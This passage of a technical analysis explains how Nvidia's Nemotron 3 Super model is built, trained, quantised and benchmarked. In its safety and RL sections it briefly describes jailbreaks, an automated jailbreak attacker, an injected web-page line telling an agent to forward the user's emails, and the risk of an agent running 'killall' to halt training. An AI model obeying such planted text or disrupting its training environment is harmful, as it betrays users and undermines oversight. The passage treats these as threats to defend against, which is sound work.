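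The most relevant test used three hybrid models with about 73 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The first had 128 ordinary experts and used 6 per token. The second had Super's arrangement of 512 small experts with 22 used per token, and the third had 512 small experts but used only 6 per token.

| Test | Ordinary, 6 of 128 | LatentMoE, 22 of 512 | LatentMoE, 6 of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
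| Active parameters | 8.1 billion | 8.0 billion | 5.9 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.1 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Code | 52.0 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Maths | 78.3 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Common sense | 81.7 | 82.1 | 80.8 |

Super's arrangement did best on every test. The version with 6 active experts, which needs less compute, got most of the improvement in general knowledge but did worse than ordinary experts in maths and common sense. Having more experts to choose from seems to help with knowledge, and using more of them at once seems to help with maths.

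This is good evidence for LatentMoE, since the total size, data and training settings were the same, and Nvidia had tuned similar settings for the ordinary design. But the comparison used only one run per design and a twenty-fifth of Super's training data. A separate pair of ordinary Transformers with 95 billion parameters showed a larger gain of 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but only half a point in maths.

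Nvidia's claim that the extra experts come at the same cost is roughly right. On two H100 chips, the LatentMoE model was 12% slower than the ordinary one when handling a single request at a time. With 4 to 128 requests at once, it ranged from 4% faster to 6% slower. The single-request slowdown conflicts with one of the design's goals, which was fast responses. Elango and colleagues think better software could reduce the difference, since current programs handle the smaller tables less efficiently.

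They also estimate that a trillion-parameter model with ordinary experts would need another 350 billion parameters to match a LatentMoE version, and would then run 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the measurements, because it comes from a private Nvidia simulator and the 350 billion is extrapolated from how MMLU scores rise with size in Qwen3 models of at most 32 billion parameters.

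### Multi-token prediction and speculative decoding

When a model serves few users, fetching parameters takes up most of each run, so checking four tokens in one run can take little longer than producing one. Checking several tokens at once requires a way to guess them first with little computation.

Super does this with a prediction head, a small added component that Nvidia trained to predict tokens beyond the next one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes how to use such predictions, a method called speculative decoding.

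1. **Draft.** After "The capital of France", the head might propose "is", "Paris" and "and".
2. **Check.** The main model processes all three in a single run and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
3. **Keep the longest accepted run.** Suppose the main model accepts "is" and "Paris" but rejects "and". It writes a full stop instead, and one run has produced three tokens. Had it accepted all three, it would have added a fourth of its own.

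Everything after a rejected token has to go, because the head predicted it from a text that no longer exists.

The rule for accepting a token ensures that drafting doesn't change what the model writes, so a bad head wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse. If the head gave the token a probability of *q* and the main model gives it *p*, the main model accepts it with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. For example, if the head gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.6, the main model accepts "Paris" 75% of the time when the head proposes it. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as it would be without drafting. After a rejection, the main model chooses among the tokens whose probabilities the head had set too low.

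If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability *α*, and the draft has *γ* tokens, the expected number of tokens per run is

1 + *α* + *α*<sup>2</sup> + … + *α*<sup>γ</sup> = (1 − *α*<sup>γ+1</sup>) / (1 − *α*)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and drafts of three tokens, the model generates an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95, tokens per pass. Drafts of seven tokens would raise the average only to 4.16, because the model can keep a drafted token only if it has accepted all the earlier ones.

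Nvidia measured Super's acceptance of drafted tokens on *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a test that its own researchers worked on and that draws varied text from 18 public sources. With drafts of seven tokens, Super averaged 3.45 tokens per run, against 3.33 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. If the 3.45 includes the token that the main model adds itself, as is usual, it corresponds to a constant acceptance rate of about 73%. Nvidia's December white paper mentioned 97% acceptance for the first two tokens, but in a smaller trial model, and SPEED-Bench is a better guide to varied use.

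Predictable text gives the best results. Super averaged 3.78 tokens per run for code and 2.82 for role-play. Qwen3-Next did better in maths and in code, where it averaged 4.32, so Super's small lead in the overall average may not carry over to coding agents.

Nvidia attributes Super's acceptance rates partly to how it trained the prediction head. A common design uses a separate head for each position, so the draft can't have more tokens than there are heads. A developer can instead apply one head repeatedly, but its accuracy drops quickly because it must work from its own guesses, which it never did in training. Nvidia trained two prediction layers that share the same parameters, so the head learned to predict at more than one distance. Its accuracy still falls further into the draft, but more slowly than that of DeepSeek-R1's head.

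Training a model to predict several tokens may also improve it when it isn't drafting. In a comparison of two models with 8 billion active parameters, Nvidia found that this training improved all seven test scores, by 1.6 points on average. The MMLU-Pro score rose the most, from 45.1 to 47.8.

### From accepted tokens to actual speed

Super averages 3.45 tokens per run, but its speedup is smaller than that because drafting and checking several tokens take time. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, measured this difference with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, paired with a separate drafting model. With two-token drafts, Gemma produced about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens per run but wrote only 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast as without drafting. Sah handled one request at a time, which is the easiest case for drafting.

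In a mixture of experts, checking a draft also means fetching more experts. If the router chose at random, four tokens would together need about 82 of the 512 experts in a layer, compared with 22 for a single token. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than they would by chance, but a lone user of Super should still gain less from drafting than a user of a dense model with the same acceptance rate. A moderately busy server is less affected because it already fetches most of the experts for other users.

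On a very busy server, computing capacity limits throughput, and rejected draft tokens waste some of that capacity. With seven-token drafts, Super processes eight positions to keep an average of 3.45 tokens. Operators can use shorter drafts. Nvidia's speed tests of drafting used one or three tokens and showed higher total output at a given speed per user than with drafting off.

In its launch announcement, Nvidia claims a speed-up of up to 3 times for structured text such as code and tool calls. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about the larger model in the family, reports that in actual use, drafts of five tokens made that model 1.46 times as fast at generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Most of the time saved came from the longest attempts, when few others were still running. Agents often write long outputs too, but their speed-up will depend on how many of them share a server.

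### Memory at 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens

Super's attention cache is small because the model has only 8 attention layers and each keeps 2 sets of keys and values. Each key or value has 128 entries, so the cache holds 2 × 8 × 2 × 128 = 4,096 numbers per token. Nvidia stores each number in 8 bits, so the cache grows by 4,096 bytes per token.

The Mamba-2 layers need a fixed amount of memory. Each layer's state has 128 × 64 × 128 numbers, or about a million. At 32 bits per number, the states of all 40 layers take 168 megabytes, and a short record of the latest tokens takes another 3 megabytes.

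OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful comparison because it has almost as many parameters, 116.8 billion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 36 attention layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, at 64 entries per key or value. Half of the layers look back only 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing at 2.4 megabytes in total. The other 18 add 2 × 18 × 8 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token. At 8 bits per number, the two totals are

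Super: 171 megabytes + 4,096 bytes × tokens

gpt-oss-120b: 2.4 megabytes + 18,432 bytes × tokens

| Length of text | Super, 32-bit state | Super, 16-bit state | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.21 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.19 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.58 GB | 0.50 GB | 1.85 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 4.27 GB | 4.18 GB | 18.4 GB |

The last figure for gpt-oss is hypothetical, because OpenAI built the model for at most 131,072 tokens. Super needs less memory than gpt-oss only for texts longer than about 11,800 tokens, or 5,900 if the state uses 16 bits per number, as it does in Nvidia's compressed versions of Super. The hybrid design therefore saves no memory over gpt-oss in an ordinary chat.

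The difference matters more to an operator with many long-running agents. A server with 100 gigabytes free after loading the model could hold about 200 histories of 100,000 tokens with Super, using a 16-bit state, and 54 with gpt-oss. But memory alone doesn't determine which model is faster, because gpt-oss has only 5.1 billion active parameters and so does less than half as much arithmetic per token outside attention.

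### What depends on Nvidia's chips

Most of these savings should hold on any modern AI chip. A smaller attention cache takes up less memory on any of them, and LatentMoE lets each token use more experts for the same amount of data. How much LatentMoE helps will vary, because chips differ in how fast they compute, read memory and communicate. Drafting doesn't need new hardware either. Sah ran the Gemma test on an A10G, an older, modest card, though also one of Nvidia's. A rival chip would still need efficient software for Mamba-2 layers and small experts, which Nvidia has already written for its own chips.

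The 4-bit number format, NVFP4, is more closely tied to Nvidia. Its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, can calculate in NVFP4 directly. A chip without this ability could store parameters in 4 bits and convert them before each calculation, which would save memory but not reduce the amount of arithmetic. For its older Hopper chips, such as the H100, Nvidia provides an 8-bit version of Super.

The launch announcement says that NVFP4 on a B200 is 4 times as fast as 8-bit numbers on an H100. The comparison changes both the chip and the format, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the format.

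Halving the size of the Mamba-2 state also works best on Blackwell. When Nvidia stored the state of an early version of Super in 16 bits with ordinary rounding, accuracy held up but answers to programming problems became 37% longer, which would have cancelled much of the saving. Nvidia fixed this with stochastic rounding, which rounds 0.3, for example, up to 1 30% of the time and down to 0 otherwise, so the errors average out instead of accumulating from token to token.

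Blackwell chips have a built-in instruction for stochastic rounding. Other chips could use 16-bit whole numbers with a separate scale for each block of 128, which kept answers within 5% of their normal length in Nvidia's tests. They could also leave the state at 32 bits, which takes 84 megabytes more per conversation.

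## March 2026: how Nemotron 3 Super was trained

Nvidia used the 4-bit format NVFP4 both to train Super and to run it. Nvidia's longest earlier 4-bit training run covered 10 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model, while Super's pretraining covered 25 trillion tokens with a model ten times the size.

### Pretraining on 25 trillion tokens

Pretraining had two phases. Nvidia chose a broad mixture of text for the first 20 trillion tokens and tried to raise the quality for the last 5 trillion. The table groups the 16 categories that *Nemotron 3 Super* lists.

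| Source | First 20 trillion tokens | Last 5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten by AI models | 33.7% | 28.6% |
| Original web pages | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Computer code | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Synthetic questions with worked answers | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| PDF documents | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Maths | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Languages other than English | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Academic text, Wikipedia, Reddit and similar | 4.1% | 1.6% |

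Nvidia gives Wikipedia as an example of the better sources in the second phase, but Wikipedia's share was 0.6% in both phases. The main change was that the share of PDFs more than doubled, mostly replacing medium-quality web pages.

At least 47% of the tokens, or nearly 12 trillion, were synthetic, counting only the rewritten web pages and the worked answers. On its model card, Nvidia (2026) also classes as synthetic much of the code and maths, which Microsoft's phi-4 extracted from web pages, and 390 billion tokens of web text that Alibaba's Qwen3 translated. Including these, the share is probably a little over half. The newest pretraining text dates from June 2025.

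Some of the new synthetic data closely resembled tests on which Nvidia reports scores. For one set, Nvidia took 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a coding test, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss models write and solve problems that combined up to four of the concepts. About 15 million problems remained after cleaning. This makes the base model's HumanEval score a weaker guide to its general ability, though it isn't the same as training on the test. The model card also lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, among the training datasets, with no explanation of how it was used. Nvidia may have used it only to filter out overlapping problems.

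The training program adjusted the parameters after every 25.2 million tokens, about a million times in all. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Nvidia raised it to 0.00045 over the first 200 billion tokens, held it there until 20 trillion tokens, and then lowered it a hundredfold by the end. Large adjustments make fast progress but keep overshooting good values, so the rate is lowered late in training to let the parameters settle.

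This makes it hard to judge a model in the middle of training, since its scores are noisy and lower than they would be after settling. To get a better estimate with little compute, Nvidia averaged the parameters of several recent checkpoints. The averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the individual checkpoints on 12 tests. Nvidia estimates that the alternative, test runs with a falling learning rate, would have used up to 4 trillion extra tokens, or 16% of the pretraining budget. The averages' advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of training, but the final base model is still an average of checkpoints from the last 500 billion tokens.

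Until this point, the training sequences had been 8,192 tokens long. Nvidia then trained the model on 34 billion tokens in sequences of about a million. This slightly lowered its maths scores, so Nvidia trained it on another 17 billion tokens, alternating between sequences of a million and 4,000. These two stages together used 0.2% as many tokens as the main run. Afterwards, the base model scored 92.3 on RULER, the test of finding facts in long texts, at 64,000 tokens but only 71.0 at a million.

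### How NVFP4 stores a number

Four bits can take 16 patterns. In NVFP4, one bit gives the sign and the other three choose among 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A typical parameter is much smaller than 0.5, so numbers need rescaling before they fit. NVFP4 rescales them in blocks of 16 neighbouring numbers, and each block has its own 8-bit scale. The scale adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

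*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the procedure. In an example block of four numbers (0.30, −0.11, 0.04 and 0.01), the scale is the largest number divided by 6, or 0.05. The procedure divides each number by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest available value. Multiplying that value by the scale gives an approximation of the original number.

| Original | Divided by 0.05 | Stored value | Restored |
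|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 |
| −0.11 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest number survives intact, while the smallest disappears.

The scale itself has to fit into 8 bits, in a format whose largest value is 448. NVFP4 therefore multiplies all the scales in a table of parameters by one shared factor:

shared factor = 6 × 448 / largest number in the table

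If the largest number in the table is 2.1, the factor is 1,280, and the block's scale becomes 0.05 × 1,280 = 64, which 8 bits can hold exactly. A result of 70 would have been rounded to 72, making the block's numbers about 3% too large.

MXFP4, the format OpenAI used for gpt-oss, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, the scale of 0.05 would round up to 0.0625, and the largest number would come back as 0.25 instead of 0.30. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats, the MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one.

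### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training involves three large multiplications per layer: one computes the layer's output, and the other two compute gradients, which determine how to adjust each parameter. Nvidia rounds the inputs of all three to 4 bits, but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters because most adjustments would be too small to change a less precise copy. The benefit is therefore faster arithmetic more than a smaller model. A GB200 chip multiplies 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and a GB300 three times as fast. Nvidia hasn't published how much time 4-bit arithmetic saved on Super's training as a whole.

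Rounding every layer this way makes training fail, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Nvidia's method has three additions besides keeping some layers at higher precision:

- **Random rounding of gradients.** Ordinary rounding turns every 0.2 into 0, so small gradients in the same direction never add up. Nvidia avoids this with stochastic rounding, as it did for the Mamba-2 state.
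- **Spreading out extreme values.** One very large number forces a large scale on its block and wipes out its neighbours. Before computing the gradients for the parameters, Nvidia multiplies both inputs by a table of positive and negative ones (a Hadamard matrix) with suitable scaling. In a block of four, this would turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. The two changes cancel out in the product.
- **Square blocks for parameters.** The output calculation reads a table along its rows, and the gradient calculation reads it along its columns. With blocks of 16 in a line, the same parameter could have two different rounded values. Nvidia uses blocks of 16 by 16 so that both calculations use the same one.

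Super's small experts mostly used NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists these exceptions.

| Part of the model | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | 16-bit | Keeps training stable |
| Attention layers' projections | 16-bit | There are few of them, so errors matter more |
| Compression before and after the experts | 16-bit | Using 4 bits would save hardly any time |
| Multi-token prediction layers | 16-bit | Protects the quality of drafts |
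| Tables that convert tokens to numbers | 16-bit | None given |
| Output step of the Mamba-2 layers | 8-bit | Too many values became zero in 4 bits |

For the last of these, Nvidia reported in its white paper on the family that rounding to 4 bits had set as many as 40% of the values to zero in Nano.

### Vanishing gradients

During Super's training, Nvidia noticed that a growing number of gradients were exactly zero. By the end of pretraining, 7% of all parameters, or more than 8 billion, had zero gradients. This coincided with whole rows and columns of parameters in some of the experts shrinking towards zero.

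To find the cause, Nvidia trained two copies of Nano on a trillion tokens each. The 4-bit copy had about three times as many zero gradients as the 16-bit copy. When Nvidia switched a partly trained 4-bit model to 16 bits, the number fell back to normal. The square blocks were part of the cause, because a block could contain both a row of large values and a row of small ones. The large values set the scale, the small values rounded to zero, and the zeros then spread to gradients elsewhere in the expert.

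The 16-bit Nano developed the same pattern, but only after many more tokens. The 4-bit format seems to speed up something that also happens in ordinary training.

Nvidia then tested a remedy on Super. At 19 trillion tokens, it started a branch of the run with everything in at least 8 bits and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. The model's predictions improved, but none of eight test scores showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia discarded the branch and finished the run in NVFP4. This is reasonable evidence that a late switch wasn't worthwhile. The test can't show whether Super would have been better with higher precision from the start, because the experts had already been shrinking for trillions of tokens.

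### The loss compared with 16-bit training

Training aims to minimise the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nvidia reports no 16-bit copy of Super to compare it with, so the best evidence comes from smaller models. The loss was less than 1% higher for the 4-bit version of Nano than for the 16-bit one. For a mixture of experts with 8 billion active parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the gap was under 0.6%. If the loss is 2, a gap of 0.6% lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 49.4%.

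The gap may widen over longer runs. Nvidia compared 4-bit with 8-bit training of the 12-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens. The difference stayed below 1% for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5%. The 4-bit version scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62 for the 8-bit version. It scored 3 points higher on school maths and 3 points lower on coding, though Nvidia suspects that noise affected the coding result.

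Outside tests have found gaps of a similar size. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured a gap of 0.94% for Nvidia's method and 0.59% for an improved one, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares several methods, but only on medium-sized models, and leaves larger production runs to future work. Super is good evidence that 4-bit training works at scale, but how much it reduced the model's accuracy is unknown.

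### Supervised fine-tuning

Nvidia fine-tuned Super on about 7 million examples, with a much larger share of agent tasks than Nano had. It did this in two stages because using a single stage made the model noticeably worse at giving short answers to long inputs.

The cause was how the training program averaged the loss. Suppose a batch has one conversation with a 9,900-token answer and another with a 100-token answer. Averaging over all tokens gives the short answer 1% of the weight. Nvidia used this average in the first stage, where it helped the model learn to reason at length. In the second stage, Nvidia averaged within each conversation first and then across conversations, which gives each answer half the weight.

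The second stage also included texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Nvidia joined related documents and had a model write questions that took at least four to seven steps of searching or reasoning across the combined text. Nano had been weak at this kind of task.

Other models wrote most of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the main ones.

| Kind of example | Models that generated or judged it |
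|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in real software | Qwen3-Coder |
| Coding from the command line | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Web search | MiniMax M2 |
| Other terminal tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| General tool use | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 |
| Customer service with tools | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, gpt-oss-120b |
| Competition maths and coding, science | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 |
| Financial questions | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 |
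| Programming Nvidia's GPUs | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b |

Nvidia used teacher models from five Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes GLM. The main American teacher was gpt-oss. Nvidia also used models from Microsoft and the French company Mistral for other parts of the data. It used the closed models Gemini 3 and GPT-5 only to write prompts for one private search dataset. Super learned mainly from Chinese models for agent tasks, where it was meant to be strongest.

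Nvidia used AI models to generate the customer-service data and filter out poor examples. One model invented a company's policies and tools, and others played the customer and the agent, acting out each scenario 16 times. Another model judged the results. Nvidia kept successful conversations but dropped any scenario in which all 16 attempts succeeded, because it was too easy, or all failed, because it might be unsolvable. This left 279,116 conversations in 838 fields of business, compared with 15,588 in five fields in Nano's equivalent set.

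As with Nano, Nvidia also removed examples that matched a list of phrases associated with nationalistic narratives.

### Reinforcement learning in 21 environments

Here, an environment is a set of tasks and a program that scores attempts at them. Super trained in 21 environment configurations drawing on 37 datasets, and made about 1.2 million attempts, or rollouts, by Nvidia's count. Nvidia used the same method DeepSeek had used for R1, also with 16 attempts at each task. In the main stage, it updated the parameters once for every 256 tasks, or 4,096 attempts. At that rate, 1.2 million attempts allow only about 290 updates, compared with a million updates in pretraining.

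The software-engineering environment had its own training stage because attempts in it were slow. Each attempt took place in a container holding a real code repository with a known bug. Super read files, edited them and ran commands through OpenHands, an open-source agent program, until it finished or ran out of turns. The environment then ran the project's tests on the altered code and gave one point if it passed and none otherwise. The containers kept their files separate from the rest of the machine but shared its running processes, so an agent that ran "killall" could have shut down the training. Nvidia blocked such commands and returned an error message with a safer alternative.

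An instruction-following environment scores answers against a rubric that Nvidia fixed in advance. If a prompt asks for a formal summary in Spanish that never names the client, the rubric could check that the answer is in Spanish, sounds formal and leaves out the client's name. A rubric can cover tasks with no single right answer, but a summary could meet every item and still be poor.

Running whole agent tasks takes a lot of computation, so Nvidia also used a shortcut called PivotRL. It took recorded solutions by the teacher models and picked out steps where Super's next action was uncertain. Super attempted only those steps, and earned a reward when its action was similar enough to the teacher's. Nvidia says this was much more efficient and avoided the harm to other abilities that imitation alone often causes. But a good action may earn nothing if it differs too much from the teacher's.

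To save time, Nvidia had some chips generate attempts while others updated the parameters, and it sent new parameters to the first group immediately. A long attempt could begin with one version of the model and end with the next, so Nvidia kept the generating chips at most one version behind and corrected for the mismatch in training. After reinforcement learning, it froze the main model and retrained the multi-token prediction layers on the model's new answers, which made their drafts much more accurate.

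### The reward model

Tests can't score a conversation for helpfulness, so Nvidia trained a separate model as a judge. Nvidia started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which is about twice Super's size. According to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the judge receives a conversation and two possible replies, scores each reply for helpfulness, and gives another score that ranks the two.

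Nvidia fine-tuned the judge on records of which answers people preferred, including votes from the Arena comparison site. It also trained the judge to apply stated principles. An earlier, smaller Nvidia judge, described on Hugging Face, also works from principles, giving an answer a higher score the better it fulfils a given principle. Nvidia used principles to steer Super's answers about its own identity and about safety. Nvidia used the judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a final stage devoted to human preferences.

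The human data should have overridden many of Qwen3's preferences. But Nvidia reports no test of whether any political slant carried over from Qwen3 to the judge or from the judge to Super. The phrase filter would not prevent this, because it removes written examples and does not affect scores.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

Super normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can turn this off, ask for less reasoning, or set a token limit, and each option needed its own training.

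Nvidia trained the model to answer without reasoning by deleting the reasoning from a random 3% of the fine-tuning examples. It trained the low-effort mode by adding short solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, which made up about 2% of the examples. In reinforcement learning, 1 to 2% of tasks used this mode, and their reward depended on both the answer and the number of tokens. These tasks covered only maths, science and, at first, coding, but Nvidia reports that the mode improved on a wide range of tests.

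When a user sets a token limit on the model's reasoning, the user's software stops the reasoning and inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. The software can go up to 500 tokens over the limit to stop at a line break. Nvidia prepared Super for this with a short extra round of fine-tuning, in which it cut 12% of the reasoning texts short at random points.

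### Safety training

Nvidia collected harmful requests from existing safety datasets and had models write new prompts covering demographic bias, copying copyrighted text, harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The new prompts also covered indirect prompt injection, a particular danger for agents. For example, a web page that an agent is summarising might contain the sentence "forward the user's emails to this address", and the agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

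Small classifiers sorted the prompts by the kind of reply they needed. Someone at risk of self-harm should receive helpline details, a plainly harmful request should get a refusal with a short reason, and a mixed request should get an answer to the harmless part. For each prompt, Nvidia generated brief reasoning about the risk and then a reply based on it, and a moderation program removed unsafe results. Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* mentions a filter for checking datasets, built on Gemma 3, a small Google model.

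Two of the reinforcement-learning environments dealt with safety. One discouraged needless refusals. For the other, Nvidia ran an automated attacker that kept rewording jailbreaks and trying them on an early version of Super. The company used the successful ones as training tasks.

This programme is fairly broad as described, but *Nemotron 3 Super* gives no safety test scores, so it doesn't show how well the training worked.

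### The 8-bit and 4-bit versions

The finished model has 16-bit parameters, and Nvidia recommends eight H100s to run it. In its launch announcement, Nvidia contrasted Super with models compressed after training, a process it said "inevitably introduces accuracy loss". But the downloadable 4-bit version of Super was also compressed after training. Pretraining in NVFP4 may have reduced the resulting accuracy loss, but Nvidia hasn't published a comparison that would show this.

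For the 8-bit version, Nvidia converted the experts and the main Mamba-2 calculations and left attention mostly at 16 bits. For the 4-bit version, converting nearly everything in the standard way lowered an early LiveCodeBench score from 72.9 to 70.2. Choosing each block's scale to minimise the total squared error, instead of fitting the largest number exactly, raised the score to 71.4.

Nvidia then used a program to choose 4-, 8- or 16-bit precision for each part of the network. The program estimated how much damage each choice would do, then picked the combination with the least total damage that averaged no more than 4.75 bits. Puzzle had chosen replacement parts for Llama in much the same way. The program chose 4 bits for all the small experts and 8 or 16 for the attention and Mamba-2 layers. The resulting model kept 99.8% of the 16-bit model's accuracy on the median test.

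| Test | Change with 8 bits (points) | Change with 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software) | – | −0.6 |
| Terminal Bench, hard tasks | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | −0.2 | 0.0 |

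Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. For example, the hard part of Terminal Bench has 48 tasks, so 1.3 points is less than one task. The drop on Multi-Challenge is the most likely to be real, because the 8-bit version lost some accuracy there too. The 4-bit conversion took under two hours on eight B200s, so repeating it is practical for a company that fine-tunes the 16-bit model.

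## March 2026: how Nemotron 3 Super performed in tests

At its release, Super did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on most tests and worse than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which had come out shortly before. Nvidia's main claim for Super was speed, and its lead in speed varied greatly with the test conditions.

### Nvidia's comparison with gpt-oss and Qwen3.5

The three models have nearly the same total size, but Super has 12.7 billion active parameters, Qwen3.5-122B about 10 billion, and gpt-oss 5.1 billion. The table gives most of the scores in the April revision of *Nemotron 3 Super*. Scores for the first five tests are without tools.

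| Test | What it asks for | Super | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answering hard exam questions | 83.7 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Harder competition maths | 93.7 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| HLE | Expert questions in many fields | 18.3 | 25.3 | 14.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Solving programming problems | 81.2 | 78.9 | 88.0 |
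| SciCode | Writing code for scientific research | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing real software bugs | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| Terminal Bench, hard tasks | Working from the command line | 25.8 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | The same, with newer tasks | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
| TauBench V2 | Customer service with tools | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 31.3 | – | 33.9 |
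| BIRD | Turning questions into database queries | 41.8 | – | 38.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| Multi-Challenge | Keeping track of a long conversation | 55.2 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| Arena-Hard V2 | Answering difficult chat requests | 73.9 | 75.2 | 90.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | Exam questions in many languages | 79.4 | 85.1 | 76.6 |
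| WMT24++ | Translating from English | 86.7 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Nvidia's full list has a few more rows, some of them variants of the same test. If TauBench counts as one result, Super beat gpt-oss in 18 of 25 results and Qwen3.5 in 6 of 23.

Nvidia describes Super's performance more favorably than these scores support. Super lost to Qwen3.5 on both language tests and to gpt-oss on translation, but Nvidia writes that it "matches or outperforms" both rivals on these tests. Nvidia also calls Super competitive in chat, though gpt-oss led by 16 points on Arena-Hard. An AI judge scores that test by comparing answers, so style may explain part of the gap.

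Several of the gaps are too small to mean anything. AIME has 30 problems, so gpt-oss's lead of 2.3 points amounts to less than one problem. Qwen3.5's lead on the hard part of Terminal Bench amounts to half a task out of 48. As with Nano, Nvidia ran only some of the tests of rival models itself. Differences in set-up could easily account for a point or two, but are unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

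The agent tests matter most because Nvidia built Super for agents. On SWE-Bench, Super scored far above gpt-oss and 6 points below Qwen3.5. Nvidia repeated the test with two other agent programs, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Super scored 59.2 with OpenCode and 53.7 with Codex, while Qwen3.5 scored 67.4 and 61.2. Qwen3.5 led with all three programs, but changing the program moved Super's score by up to 7 points, about as much as switching from Super to Qwen3.5. SWE-Bench data is also on the list of Super's training datasets, which is a reason to trust other coding results more than this one.

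TauBench has three parts, in which the model plays an agent for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Super and Qwen3.5 scored about the same on the shop part. On the phone company part, where the simulated customer must also carry out steps on their own device, Qwen3.5 scored 95.0 and Super 64.4. That part accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their averages.

### Recall and reasoning over long texts

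*Open-Source Speed Demon* points out that Nvidia itself developed RULER, which tests how well models find facts in long texts. At a million tokens, the release version of *Nemotron 3 Super* gives scores of 91.75% for Super, 91.33% for Qwen3.5 and 22.30% for gpt-oss. In April, Nvidia revised Super's score to 91.64%.

On its release page, Nvidia presents this as outperforming both models. The comparison with gpt-oss is hardly fair, because Nvidia compares the two only at context lengths at least twice the maximum OpenAI built that model for.

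Super's lead over Qwen3.5 on RULER is smaller than the variation in Super's own scores when Nvidia repeats the test, so the two are effectively tied. Using 100 samples per task, Nvidia first reported 95.67 at 512,000 tokens and then 95.22. The model card lists 96.09 from a rerun with 500 samples per task. That rerun stopped at 512,000 tokens, so the million-token score still comes from 100 samples per task.

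Nvidia's authorship of RULER doesn't make the test invalid, since anyone can run it and Qwen3.5 does just as well. The bigger problem is that RULER is now too easy to show differences between good models at most context lengths, and finding a hidden item is a small part of what an agent does with a long history.

AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, is more informative. Nano's poor score of 35.9 was consistent with MiniMax's complaint about hybrid models. But Super scored 58.3 after extra training on multi-step questions, and Qwen3.5, also a hybrid, scored 66.9. These results make it unlikely that Nano's weakness came mainly from having few attention layers.

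Nvidia's instructions for two of the three serving programs it covers set the limit at about 256,000 tokens, so operators have to raise the limit to use the full million.

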